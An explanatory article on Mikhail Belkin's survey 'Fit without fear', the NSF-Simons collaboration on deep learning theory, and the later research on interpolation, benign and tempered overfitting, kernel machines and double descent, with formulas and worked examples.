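# Mikhail Belkin's survey "Fit without fear" and the NSF-Simons collaboration on deep learning theory

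## What is "Fit without fear", and what was its place in the collaboration?

*Fit without fear* (2021), by Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, surveys the mathematical theory of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks on data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. People who train these networks often let them fit the training examples exactly, or nearly so, and often use more parameters than there are examples. Belkin argues that neither practice has to lead to bad predictions, contrary to what statisticians had long taught, and that studying the exact fit is a good way to find out why deep learning works.

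Belkin posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 29 May 2021. *Acta Numerica*, a yearly volume of surveys in numerical mathematics, which had invited the survey, published it online on 4 August. It appeared amid a dispute over the gap between theory and practice in machine learning. Deep learning had become the best available method for computer vision, the game of Go and protein structure, but the statistical learning theory of the 1990s and 2000s could neither explain this success nor help anyone design a better network. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the practice of machine learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun responded by accusing the theorists of looking for their keys under the lamp post because the light was there.

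Belkin calls "Fit without fear" subjective, "somewhat impressionistic and, to a degree, conjectural", and asks readers not to take it as a definitive account. The discussion is mostly informal. Theorems, experimental regularities and Belkin's own hunches appear close together, so readers have to keep track of which is which.

### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Belkin's opening example is a program that tells cats from dogs. Someone supplies $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_i$, where $-1$ stands for "cat" and $1$ for "dog". The usual assumption is that these pairs, and all future ones, are independent draws from a single probability distribution. A predictor $f$ then has two error rates. Its training error, or empirical risk, is its average loss on the $n$ examples, and its expected risk is its average loss on a fresh draw:

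$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x), y).$$

In classification, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For predicting a number, statisticians usually use the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Nobody can compute the expected risk, because nobody knows the distribution. Researchers estimate it with the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training. A predictor generalizes if it does well on examples it did not train on.

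Real labels contain mistakes, and random mistakes are called label noise. Suppose the original labels are all correct and someone replaces 20% of them with coin flips. About half of the flips give the right answer, so about 10% of the labels are now wrong. A predictor that recognizes every cat and every dog will still disagree with about 10% of the labels in a fresh sample corrupted in the same way, and no predictor can do better on average. This minimum error rate is the Bayes risk. A predictor with zero training error on the corrupted data has reproduced the wrong labels along with the right ones.

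The question is whether that does any harm, and the word "overfitting" tends to imply that it does. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*, the companion survey in the same volume of *Acta Numerica*, that people often use the word to mean both fitting the data more closely than one should expect to and predicting badly as a result. They keep only the first meaning, so a model can overfit in their sense without predicting badly.

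The classical reason to expect damage comes from Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning. One fixes a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors and picks the one with the lowest training error. The guarantee that this works is a uniform bound, an inequality that holds with high probability for every predictor in the class at once:

$$R(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f) < O^*\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{cap}(\mathcal{H})}{n}}\right) \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{H}.$$

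Here $\text{cap}(\mathcal{H})$, the capacity, measures how rich the class is. One such measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If we ignore the constants and logarithmic factors that $O^*$ leaves out, a class of capacity 100 and a sample of 10,000 give a gap of at most 0.1, so the training error is a decent guide to the expected risk. Belkin calls such guarantees "what you see is what you get". If the capacity is as large as the sample size, the right-hand side is about 1 and the inequality is useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

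The result is a U-shaped curve. With a very small class, no candidate captures the pattern in the data, and both errors are high. As the class grows, the training error falls but the capacity term rises, and past some point the rise outweighs the fall. Vapnik advised enlarging the class until the two balance, at the bottom of the U. Zero training error lies well up the right-hand side. Belkin quotes two textbooks to show how settled this view was. László Györfi and his co-authors dismissed a procedure because it might produce a function that passes through all the data and is therefore "not a reasonable estimate". Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warned that a model with zero training error has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

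Belkin's terms describe the far side of that curve. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the mislabeled ones. This amounts to solving a system of $n$ equations, one for each example, in $M$ unknowns, one for each parameter. Over-parameterization means having enough parameters to solve the system whatever the labels are, which typically requires $M$ to be larger than $n$. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Beyond it there are usually infinitely many exact fits, some of which predict well and others very badly, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one of these fits rather than another. When the bias comes from the training algorithm rather than from an explicit penalty in the objective, researchers call it implicit regularization.

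Practitioners had already moved to this side of the threshold, or close to it. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit. In a 2017 tutorial Ruslan Salakhutdinov advised building a very big system and making sure "you hit the zero training error". The largest networks had fewer than a billion parameters in 2016 and more than a trillion by the time Belkin wrote the survey.

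Belkin's claim is weaker than his title might suggest, since he says outright that good prediction does not require interpolation. In some models a penalty on complexity provably does better than an exact fit, and people who train neural networks usually stop before the fit is exact. He finds it remarkable that exact fits to noisy data often come close to the best possible predictor. He also concentrates on exact fits because, when every candidate has zero training error, one can study the inductive bias without having to weigh it against the quality of the fit.

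### The collaboration and its three hypotheses

When the survey came out, Belkin was a principal investigator in the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning. The collaboration came out of a joint program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science. NSF posted the call on 30 January 2020, with full proposals due by the end of April. The collaboration was one of two winning teams, and the other, THEORINET, was based at Johns Hopkins University. NSF put the funding at $10 million for each team over five years.

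Peter Bartlett of Berkeley directed Belkin's team, with his Berkeley colleague Bin Yu as co-investigator. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* page lists the other principal investigators: Emmanuel Abbé (EPFL), Belkin, Amit Daniely (Hebrew University), Andrea Montanari (Stanford), Alexander Rakhlin (MIT), Nathan Srebro (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) and Roman Vershynin (UC Irvine). Elchanan Mossel and Nike Sun of MIT were also co-investigators. Berkeley's announcement of 25 August 2020, which BigDATAwire reprinted as *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project Studying Theoretical Basis* (2020), also mentions two industry advisers, one from Google and one from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

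The team built its agenda on three hypotheses:

- over-parameterization allows efficient optimization;
- interpolation with implicit regularization enables generalization;
- depth, the stacking of many layers, gives a network representational richness through compositionality, that is, by building complicated functions out of simpler ones.

Belkin's survey makes a case for the collaboration's hypotheses about optimization and generalization. On optimization, he argues that adding parameters changes the shape of the training problem so that simple gradient methods can reach an exact fit. His position on generalization matches the collaboration's less closely. The collaboration uses the word "enables", whereas Belkin is careful to say that interpolation is compatible with good prediction but not necessary for it. His account of implicit regularization is also complete only for linear models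 and for kernel machines, which predict by a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. For deep networks in general, he writes, theorists are still far from a thorough understanding of why training finds solutions that predict well.

Belkin offers almost no support for the collaboration's hypothesis about depth. He takes up depth at the very end, where he jokes that it is "last and, possibly, least" and says that its importance is "still not well-understood". Most of the phenomena he describes are driven by width, the number of units in a layer. Wider networks generally do better than narrow ones, but very deep ones can do worse. The collaboration's hypothesis concerns the functions that deep networks can represent, which Belkin hardly discusses, so these observations don't refute it.

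### Who should get the credit

The survey and the collaboration's proposal most likely drew on the same earlier work, a good part of it by people who later joined the team. The dates make it unlikely that the survey is a report of the collaboration's results. Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the period of the NSF award as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025, so Belkin posted his survey nine months into a five-year project. Much of the work he synthesizes is from 2018 to 2020. The experiments on kernel machines that fit noisy labels are from 2018, as is the theorem by Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler (none of them on the team) that connects very wide networks to kernels. In 2019, Belkin and three co-authors published the paper that proposed double descent, a test-error curve that falls a second time beyond the interpolation threshold. Bartlett and three co-authors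 published their theorem on harmless overfitting in linear regression in 2020. Belkin also credits conversations during two programs, in spring 2017 and summer 2019, at the Simons Institute, a research center at Berkeley that is separate from the Simons Foundation.

The acknowledgements are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. In the preprint, Belkin thanks NSF and the Simons Foundation for financial support but doesn't name the collaboration or an award. NSF links the published article to award 2050360, while the collaboration's award is 2031883. It seems fair to call the survey a member's statement of ideas that the collaboration shared, but not the collaboration's product.

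### The companion survey

Bartlett and colleagues do name the collaboration, with the award numbers of both funders, and they thank Belkin among its other members. Their manuscript carries the date 17 March 2021, about ten weeks before Belkin posted his. They state two working hypotheses, which are sharper versions of the collaboration's first two. The one on optimization is that training becomes tractable if and only if the model has sufficiently many more parameters than there are data points to fit. The one on generalization is that a trained network splits into two parts,

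$$\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta,$$

where $\hat f_0$ is simple and does the predicting, and $\Delta$ is spiky: it lets the function pass through the noisy labels but has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere. Depth gets no more support here than from Belkin. Bartlett and colleagues remark that none of the results they review show any benefit of depth for optimization or generalization, though they think it likely that depth is crucial for expressing natural functions economically.

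Bartlett and colleagues wrote the longer and more technical of the two surveys, with full proofs in the appendices. They concentrate on regression with squared loss and on models that are linear in their parameters, and this narrower scope lets them be more precise. For example, they give an exact formula for the test error of a two-layer network whose first layer stays random, in the limit of large size. The formula bears directly on Belkin's theme because it shows that fitting the data exactly, or almost exactly, gives the lowest risk when the ratio of signal to noise is above a certain threshold, while some explicit regularization does better below it. Belkin proves less but covers more topics, including nearest-neighbor rules, the efficiency of training on small random batches, the choice of loss function, and adversarial examples (inputs altered imperceptibly to fool a network). He refers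 readers to the companion survey for details on linear regression and kernels.

Belkin and Bartlett and colleagues also emphasize different purposes for the extra parameters. Bartlett and colleagues insist that the real motivation for over-parameterization is "not statistical but computational", because big models are easier to train and, surprisingly, their predictions do not suffer. Belkin gives the extra parameters a statistical role too, arguing that a larger model can contain a smoother exact fit, which should predict better. He is also more hopeful about kernels. He takes the link between wide networks and kernel machines as evidence that kernels are a key to deep learning, though he leaves open whether they can explain the performance of real networks. Bartlett and colleagues use the same link for most of their theorems, but they also describe another, perhaps more realistic, way of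 scaling wide networks, in which the networks behave in an essentially different way.

### What the collaboration did afterwards

The team planned a postdoc program, an annual summer school and public workshops. Its name also appears on papers, including one by Frederic Koehler and colleagues on uniform bounds for interpolating predictors, which lists it as an affiliation. The fullest public record of its work comes from the annual meetings it shared with THEORINET. The Simons Foundation's page for the *2021 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* shows that the survey's themes were central in the first year. Montanari opened the meeting with a talk on interpolating models, and Gil Kur of MIT presented necessary conditions for an exact fit to noisy data to predict well.

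Three years later, the talks covered a wider range of topics. Those at the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning's *MoDL Collaboration Meeting 2024*, held in San Diego in May, ranged from perceptrons to linear regression with biased samples. At the Simons Foundation's 2024 annual meeting in September, Mossel discussed the neglected hypothesis and asked for natural models of data in which good inference provably needs depth. Belkin spoke about grokking, in which a model's accuracy on new examples jumps from chance to near perfect some time after it has fitted the training set. He linked the jump to the learning of features, meaning representations suited to the task, and said that theorists were still far from understanding how even two-layer networks learn fairly simple problems. The Simons Foundation's 2025 annual meeting, on 25 and 26 September, took place a few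 weeks after the NSF award's end date. Its talks covered topics from watermarks for machine-written text to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it, and Bartlett spoke on the benefits of stopping training early.

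## How can a model that fits noisy data exactly still predict well?

A model can reproduce wrong labels and still predict well if each wrong label affects its predictions only in a small region around its training example. Theorists have built methods that provably work this way. It is less clear whether kernel machines and neural networks do the same, and Belkin's later work is less favorable to the idea than his survey.

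The classical uniform bound, which limits the gap between expected risk and training risk to order $\sqrt{\text{cap}(\mathcal{H})/n}$, has trouble explaining how a model that fits noisy data exactly can predict well. Such a model has zero training risk, so the gap equals its expected risk. If the labels contained no noise, that gap might be small and a bound might still explain it. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues had shown in 2017 that networks with zero training error predict well, but Belkin points out that their argument did not rule out this explanation. Doing so required data with a known amount of noise.

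### The experiment with randomized labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, ran the test on kernel machines. As the measure of similarity $K(x,z)$ they used the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2s^2}$, and the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-z\|/s}$, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded. In both cases the predictor is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x_i, x), \qquad \alpha = \mathbf{K}^{-1} y,$$

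where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities between training inputs and $y$ is the list of labels. Solving these $n$ linear equations gives the only function of this form that passes through every label. It is also the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit that is smallest by the kernel's own measure of size.

They then randomized a fraction $q$ of the labels in both the training and test sets. With two classes and clean original labels, this raises the Bayes risk from 0 to $q/2$. One dataset was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in ten classes. Another was synthetic, with 50 coordinates, only one of which carried information. Its two classes overlapped, so the Bayes risk was 15.9% even before any labels were randomized. At $q = 0.8$, the Bayes risk is about 43% on the synthetic data and at least 72% on MNIST, while guessing gives error rates of 50% and 90%. The test error of the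 exact fits stayed close to the Bayes risk as the noise increased, especially with the Laplace kernel, and at $q = 0.8$ they still did clearly better than guessing.

Existing theory could not explain why kernel machines that fit noisy data exactly still predict well. Belkin and colleagues proved that, with noisy labels, any Gaussian-kernel function that fits the data by a fixed margin must have a norm of at least $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. Most bounds for kernel machines contain a power of the norm divided by a power of $n$, so they go to infinity as $n$ grows. In one experiment on well-separated classes, 1% of label noise raised the norm more than tenfold but hardly changed the accuracy. The difficulty of fitting noise was also a poor guide to test performance. To fit random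 labels on MNIST, the Laplace kernel needed 7 passes through the data and the Gaussian needed 873, yet the two performed about equally well on test data.

### How tight a useful bound would have to be

Belkin's survey turns the experiment into a general argument. Take two classes with clean original labels and set $q = 0.8$. No predictor can have an expected error below 0.4 on the corrupted data, so a correct bound on an exact fit must be at least 0.4. Guessing has an error of 0.5, so a bound above 0.5 is useless. Together,

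$$0.4 \;\le\; O^*\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{cap}(\mathcal{H})}{n}}\right) \;\le\; 0.5.$$

The bound must therefore be tight to within a factor of $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. Typical bounds contain logarithms and constants that make such precision impossible. A bound that explains near-optimal prediction at every noise level must also rise and fall with $q$, since at $q = 0.2$ the best achievable error is only 0.1. Belkin finds it hard to see how a capacity term made of norms or similar quantities could "magically" depend on the noise level in this way.

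Belkin had been more guarded in 2018. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, his paper with Daniel Hsu and Partha Mitra, called the existence of suitable capacity bounds "open for debate". By 2021 he held that uniform bounds, whatever their capacity term, were incompatible with good prediction by models that fit noisy data exactly. In support, he could cite Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, who had proved such an incompatibility in certain settings, and Peter Bartlett and Philip Long, who had ruled out good bounds for a broad range of models.

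### Keeping the noise local

The simplest method that fits noisy data exactly and has a guarantee is the one-nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. With enough data, that label is effectively an independent noisy draw for the same input. If each label is wrong with probability $p$, the copied label disagrees with a fresh one with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 9.5%, compared with a Bayes risk of 5%. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the rule's error is at most twice the Bayes risk in the limit of large data. Averaging the labels of several neighbors is the usual way to reduce the error, but the resulting rule no longer fits the data exactly.

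Belkin, Hsu and Mitra studied an improved method, simplicial interpolation, that still fits the training data exactly. It divides the space between the training points into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with a training point at every corner. Inside each simplex, the method takes a weighted average of the corner labels, and each corner's weight falls linearly from 1 at the corner to 0 on the opposite face. The prediction is the sign of this average.

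Suppose the correct label is $+1$ throughout a simplex, but noise has changed one corner's label to $-1$. Linear interpolation then predicts the wrong label only where that corner has more than half the weight. This region is a copy of the simplex with sides half as long, so it fills a fraction $1/2^d$ of the volume. That is a quarter of a triangle and about 0.1% of a ten-dimensional simplex. The nearest-neighbor rule does much worse. In a regular simplex, it assigns each corner an equal share of the volume, so it is wrong on a fraction $1/(d+1)$, which is a third of the triangle and 9% in ten dimensions. Linear interpolation uses information from all the corners, as Hsu (2019) explains in *Predictive models from interpolation*.

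The theorem also covers realistic noise, where a simplex may have several bad corners. In the limit of large data, the excess risk of simplicial interpolation over the Bayes risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and under extra conditions it shrinks exponentially with $d$. But for any fixed $d$, some excess remains no matter how much data there is.

A third method removes it. This one averages the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbors $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ with weights that become infinite at distance zero:

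$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, y_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \|x - x_{(i)}\|^{-\delta}, \quad 0 < \delta < d/2.$$

As $x$ approaches a training point, that point's weight dominates and the prediction approaches the point's label, so the fit is exact. In most other places no single neighbor dominates, and the noise averages out. The resulting curve stays near the truth except for a narrow spike at each training point. Bartlett and colleagues describe a closely related method as a smooth estimate plus small spikes. They conjecture that a trained neural network's predictor splits in the same way, into $\hat f_0$ and $\Delta$.

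Mitra's *Fitting Elephants* (2021) sketches why the method is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the Bayes risk as data grow. Averaging $k$ labels leaves a random error of order $1/k$, and using more distant neighbors adds a systematic error that shrinks as the data become denser. Both errors vanish if $k$ grows with $n$, but more slowly. For a function whose slope is bounded, the best choice of $k$ gives a squared error of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, the best rate that any method can guarantee for such functions. Belkin, Alexander Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov obtained optimal rates for a related scheme in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018). Luc Devroye, László Györfi (whose textbook dismissed exact fits) and Adam Krzyżak had already proved consistency for a similar scheme in 1998, though without a rate.

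The guarantee requires a lot of data in high dimensions. Mitra estimates that bringing the excess error down to about 0.1 takes around a million examples when $d = 10$, and the same formula gives $10^{11}$ when $d = 20$. More importantly, none of these methods involves training. They combine the labels directly, whereas kernel machines and networks solve an optimization problem. Belkin remarks that a kernel machine consistently predicts better than a plain weighted average with the same kernel, and that he knows of no compelling theory that explains why. The constructions prove that an exact fit to noise is compatible with optimal prediction, but they don't establish that neural networks achieve this in the same way.

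### Errors close to every input

Belkin connects fitting noisy labels exactly with vulnerability to adversarial examples. Suppose every label has some fixed chance of being wrong. As the training set grows, a mislabeled example will appear arbitrarily close to any input $x$, and a model that fits the data exactly will give the wrong answer at that example. A small, well-chosen change to $x$ is then enough to flip a correct prediction.

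If the method is also consistent, the regions of error take up a vanishing share of the space even as they come close to every point in it. Belkin compares them to raisins in bread. This agrees with observations of neural networks, where a random change to an image rarely causes an error, but a deliberate search easily finds a change that does.

The theorem supports fewer conclusions about real networks than this might suggest. It requires label noise, although the survey's closing table lists adversarial examples in the over-parameterized regime as "unavoidable" without qualification. It also requires very dense data. A million points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube are about a quarter of the cube's side apart, which is not an imperceptible distance. Belkin acknowledges other explanations for adversarial examples and thinks several effects probably combine.

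### A uniform bound that registers the noise

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, found a capacity term for linear regression of the kind Belkin thought implausible. Their model has Gaussian inputs $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and labels $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + \xi$, where $w^*$ is the true coefficient vector and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayes risk under squared loss is therefore $\sigma^2$.

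They changed the classical bound by applying it only to predictors with zero training error and coefficient norm at most $B$. For all of these at once, the expected risk is at most about

$$\frac{B^2\, \text{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where the trace $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the average squared length of an input. The constant in front tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so the bound can meet the demand for tightness. What remains is to find how large $B$ must be for the class to contain an exact fit. If the inputs vary a little in very many directions, far more than there are examples, a norm of about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{n/\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$ is enough. The first term covers the signal and the second covers the noise. Substituting this for $B$ gives

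$$\left(\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}}\right)^{2} \frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n} = \left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}}\right)^{2}.$$

When the last term goes to zero, the bound approaches $\sigma^2$, the Bayes risk. A refined version also allows strong directions, as long as there are few of them compared with $n$. The bound doesn't require knowing the noise level, because noisier labels take a longer coefficient vector to fit, which increases $B$. It also covers exact fits whose norm is slightly above the minimum. If the signal term is negligible, a norm 10% above the minimum gives a bound of $1.21\sigma^2$.

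Koehler and colleagues explain that the result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem, which excludes only bounds that cannot use the fact that the training error is zero. The result does contradict Belkin's claim that the nature of the capacity term makes no difference. He is still right that the training error, which is zero whatever $\sigma$ is, does not indicate the expected risk. The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold more widely. They leave deep networks as an open challenge.

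### Benign, tempered and catastrophic fits

The second correction concerns how close to optimal the exact fits are. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022), which Belkin co-wrote and the collaboration helped to fund, sorts learning methods by what happens to their expected risk as the number of examples goes to infinity.

| Type of fit | Limit of the expected risk | Exact fits of this type |
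|---|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes risk | Weighted averages with suitable singular weights |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes risk, but better than guessing (classification) or finite (regression) | One nearest neighbor, simplicial interpolation, Laplace kernel |
| Catastrophic | As bad as guessing (classification) or infinite (regression) | Gaussian kernel |

They classified neural networks trained to an exact fit as tempered. In their main experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that they reduced to two classes, animals and vehicles. They flipped up to half of the training labels, trained to an exact fit on larger and larger samples, and measured the error on clean test labels. A benign method would approach the error of the best predictor at any flip rate below one half. The network's error instead leveled off at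 a value that rose with the flip rate, by roughly one percentage point for each point of noise. The nearest-neighbor rule's error rises at about the same rate, because on clean test labels it is wrong about as often as the training labels are. When they stopped training early, the networks came much closer to benign behavior.

For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues derived the limiting error of an exact fit from the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the kernel weights each of a series of increasingly fine patterns. If the $i$-th eigenvalue falls off like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the limiting squared error is $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the Bayes risk. Slower decay brings the error closer to the Bayes risk because a long tail of small eigenvalues acts like a penalty on complexity. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, which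 simulations supported.

For the Laplace kernel, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so the excess error is about $\sigma^2/d$. In one dimension the exact fit doubles the Bayes risk. In 50 dimensions, as in the synthetic data of 2018, the excess would be 2% of the Bayes risk. This largely reconciles the two papers, since a tempered method can look benign when the dimension is high. The match is approximate because the theorem concerns squared error, while the 2018 experiment counted misclassifications. The simulations also did not settle whether the excess is exactly $1/d$ or a smaller multiple of it.

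The noisy test labels in the 2018 experiment also shrink the measured gap between a predictor and the Bayes risk. Suppose a two-class predictor is wrong on a fraction $e$ of clean test labels. After randomization at rate $q$, its measured error is $q/2 + (1-q)e$, so its excess over the Bayes risk falls from $e$ to $(1-q)e$. At $q = 0.8$ the nearest-neighbor rule is wrong on 40% of clean labels, yet its measured error would be 0.48 against a Bayes risk of 0.40. The 80% setting is the most striking part of the experiment, but lower noise levels are better for distinguishing near-optimal predictors from mediocre ones.

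The Gaussian kernel's good results in 2018 also seem to conflict with its place in the catastrophic group, but the datasets were probably too small for catastrophic overfitting to appear. In simulations with inputs of about a thousand dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues saw none with up to a million examples, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

Later theory has mostly kept the tempered category. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) lists several studies that found tempered behavior in kernel methods and other exact fits. For neural networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on error that stops improving at a level proportional to the share of corrupted labels. This is consistent with tempered behavior, but an upper bound cannot prove that the error stays that high. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) separates the noise a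 model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. In one of its examples, a learner that memorizes every label but takes a local majority vote on new inputs has an excess error of 0.001, while the nearest-neighbor rule, which stores just as much noise, has an excess error of about 0.12.

Which training examples have noisy labels may matter as much as how many do. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes image networks trained on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. The larger networks reached their best test performance after they had fitted all the random labels, and lost little with further training. All the noise was in the car images, which a network can tell apart from cats and dogs, whereas Mallinar and colleagues spread the noise over the whole training set.

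## Why can extra parameters help both prediction and training?

Extra parameters can help prediction because a larger model can fit the training data exactly in more ways, some of them simpler than any available to a smaller model, and ordinary training tends to find a simple one. They help training because a system with more unknowns than equations usually has curves or surfaces of solutions, which are easier for a downhill search to reach. Theorists have proved versions of both claims for linear models. For neural networks, they have proved results about training when the layers are very wide, but the evidence that extra parameters improve prediction is mostly experimental.

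A small example shows most of the mechanisms. Suppose a linear model with two weights predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has features $(1, 1)$ and label 1. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits exactly, including $(1, 0)$, which has norm 1, and $(1/2, 1/2)$, which has norm about 0.71. These two fits agree on the training example, but for a new input $(1, -1)$ the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

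### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on the same 10,000 MNIST digits. The models used random Fourier features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{\sqrt{-1}\,\langle v_k, x\rangle}.$$

This is a network with one hidden layer whose inner weights $v_k$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the $N$ coefficients $a_k$, using least squares. When many sets of coefficients fitted equally well, Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm.

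The test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as $N$ approached 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the threshold, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at the threshold and then fell. As $N$ goes to infinity, the model approaches the Gaussian kernel machine, which did better than every finite model.

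At the threshold there are as many unknowns as equations, so there is usually only one exact fit, and training has to take it however wild it is. Features that are barely present in the data must then account for the last discrepancies, which takes large coefficients. With more features there is a choice. Belkin explains the second descent by inclusion. If a class $\mathcal{H}_1$ lies inside a larger class $\mathcal{H}_2$, then every exact fit in $\mathcal{H}_1$ is also in $\mathcal{H}_2$. Writing $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$ for the two sets of exact fits, we have

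$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{S}_2} \|f\| \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{S}_1} \|f\|.$$

In the small example, a model that uses only the first feature has one exact fit, with norm 1. Adding the second feature keeps that fit, as $(1, 0)$, and makes the shorter $(1/2, 1/2)$ available. Belkin and colleagues show the same effect with ten data points on a line. Going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the norm from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. (They multiplied the norms by $\sqrt{N}$, since a norm can also shrink merely because more coefficients share the same work.)

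However, the inequality is about norms, and a smaller norm means a smaller error only if the norm measures the right kind of simplicity. Suppose the true label always equals the first feature. Then $(1, 0)$ is the correct rule, and the extra feature makes prediction worse, because the minimum-norm fit predicts 0 at $(1, -1)$, where the true label is 1. If the true label is instead the average of the two features, the minimum-norm fit is correct.

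For data without noise, Belkin and colleagues proved a partial justification for small norms. If a function $h^*$ in the Gaussian kernel's function space generates the labels, then with high probability any exact fit $h$ from that space satisfies

$$\sup_x |h(x) - h^*(x)| < A e^{-B (n/\log n)^{1/d}} \left(\|h^*\| + \|h\|\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The minimum-norm fit has a norm no larger than that of $h^*$, so it gets the smallest bound. Label noise spoils the guarantee, because the norm of an exact fit then grows exponentially as well.

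Belkin and colleagues also found the double descent shape in random forests and in small neural networks with all their weights trained. With 4,000 images of digits and ten outputs, a two-layer network reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Below the threshold the results depended heavily on the starting weights, so they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step the curve was much noisier but had the same shape. The peak is narrow and early stopping tends to hide it, which helps to explain why practitioners could miss it. By the same calculation, a network trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve described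 them better.

### Earlier sightings, and an exact curve

Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) by listing earlier examples, all for minimum-norm linear regression. In 1989 F. Vallet and co-authors found the peak on artificial data by varying the number of training examples instead of the model's size. Manfred Opper and co-authors gave the first theoretical result in 1990. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that adding purely random features could improve a classifier stuck at the peak. Duin published curves on real data in 2000 that looked much like those of Belkin and colleagues from 2018.

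In Vallet's version, the peak appears where the number of examples equals the number of features, so collecting more data can make a model of fixed size worse if it brings the two numbers together. Duin's experiments showed no peak for the linear support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between two classes instead of minimizing squared error. In a letter cited in Belkin's survey, Loog and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 results went significantly beyond the earlier work by including neural networks and random forests.

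For some simple models, theorists can now calculate the whole curve. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study a signal with $D$ unknown coefficients, of which a model fits a random $p$ using $n$ noisy observations. The signal has total energy 1 and the noise has total energy $\sigma^2$. For large $D$ and $p > n$, the squared error of the recovered coefficients approaches

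$$1 - 2\frac{n}{D} + (1+\sigma^2)\,\frac{\frac{n}{D}\left(1 - \frac{n}{D}\right)}{\frac{p}{D} - \frac{n}{D}}.$$

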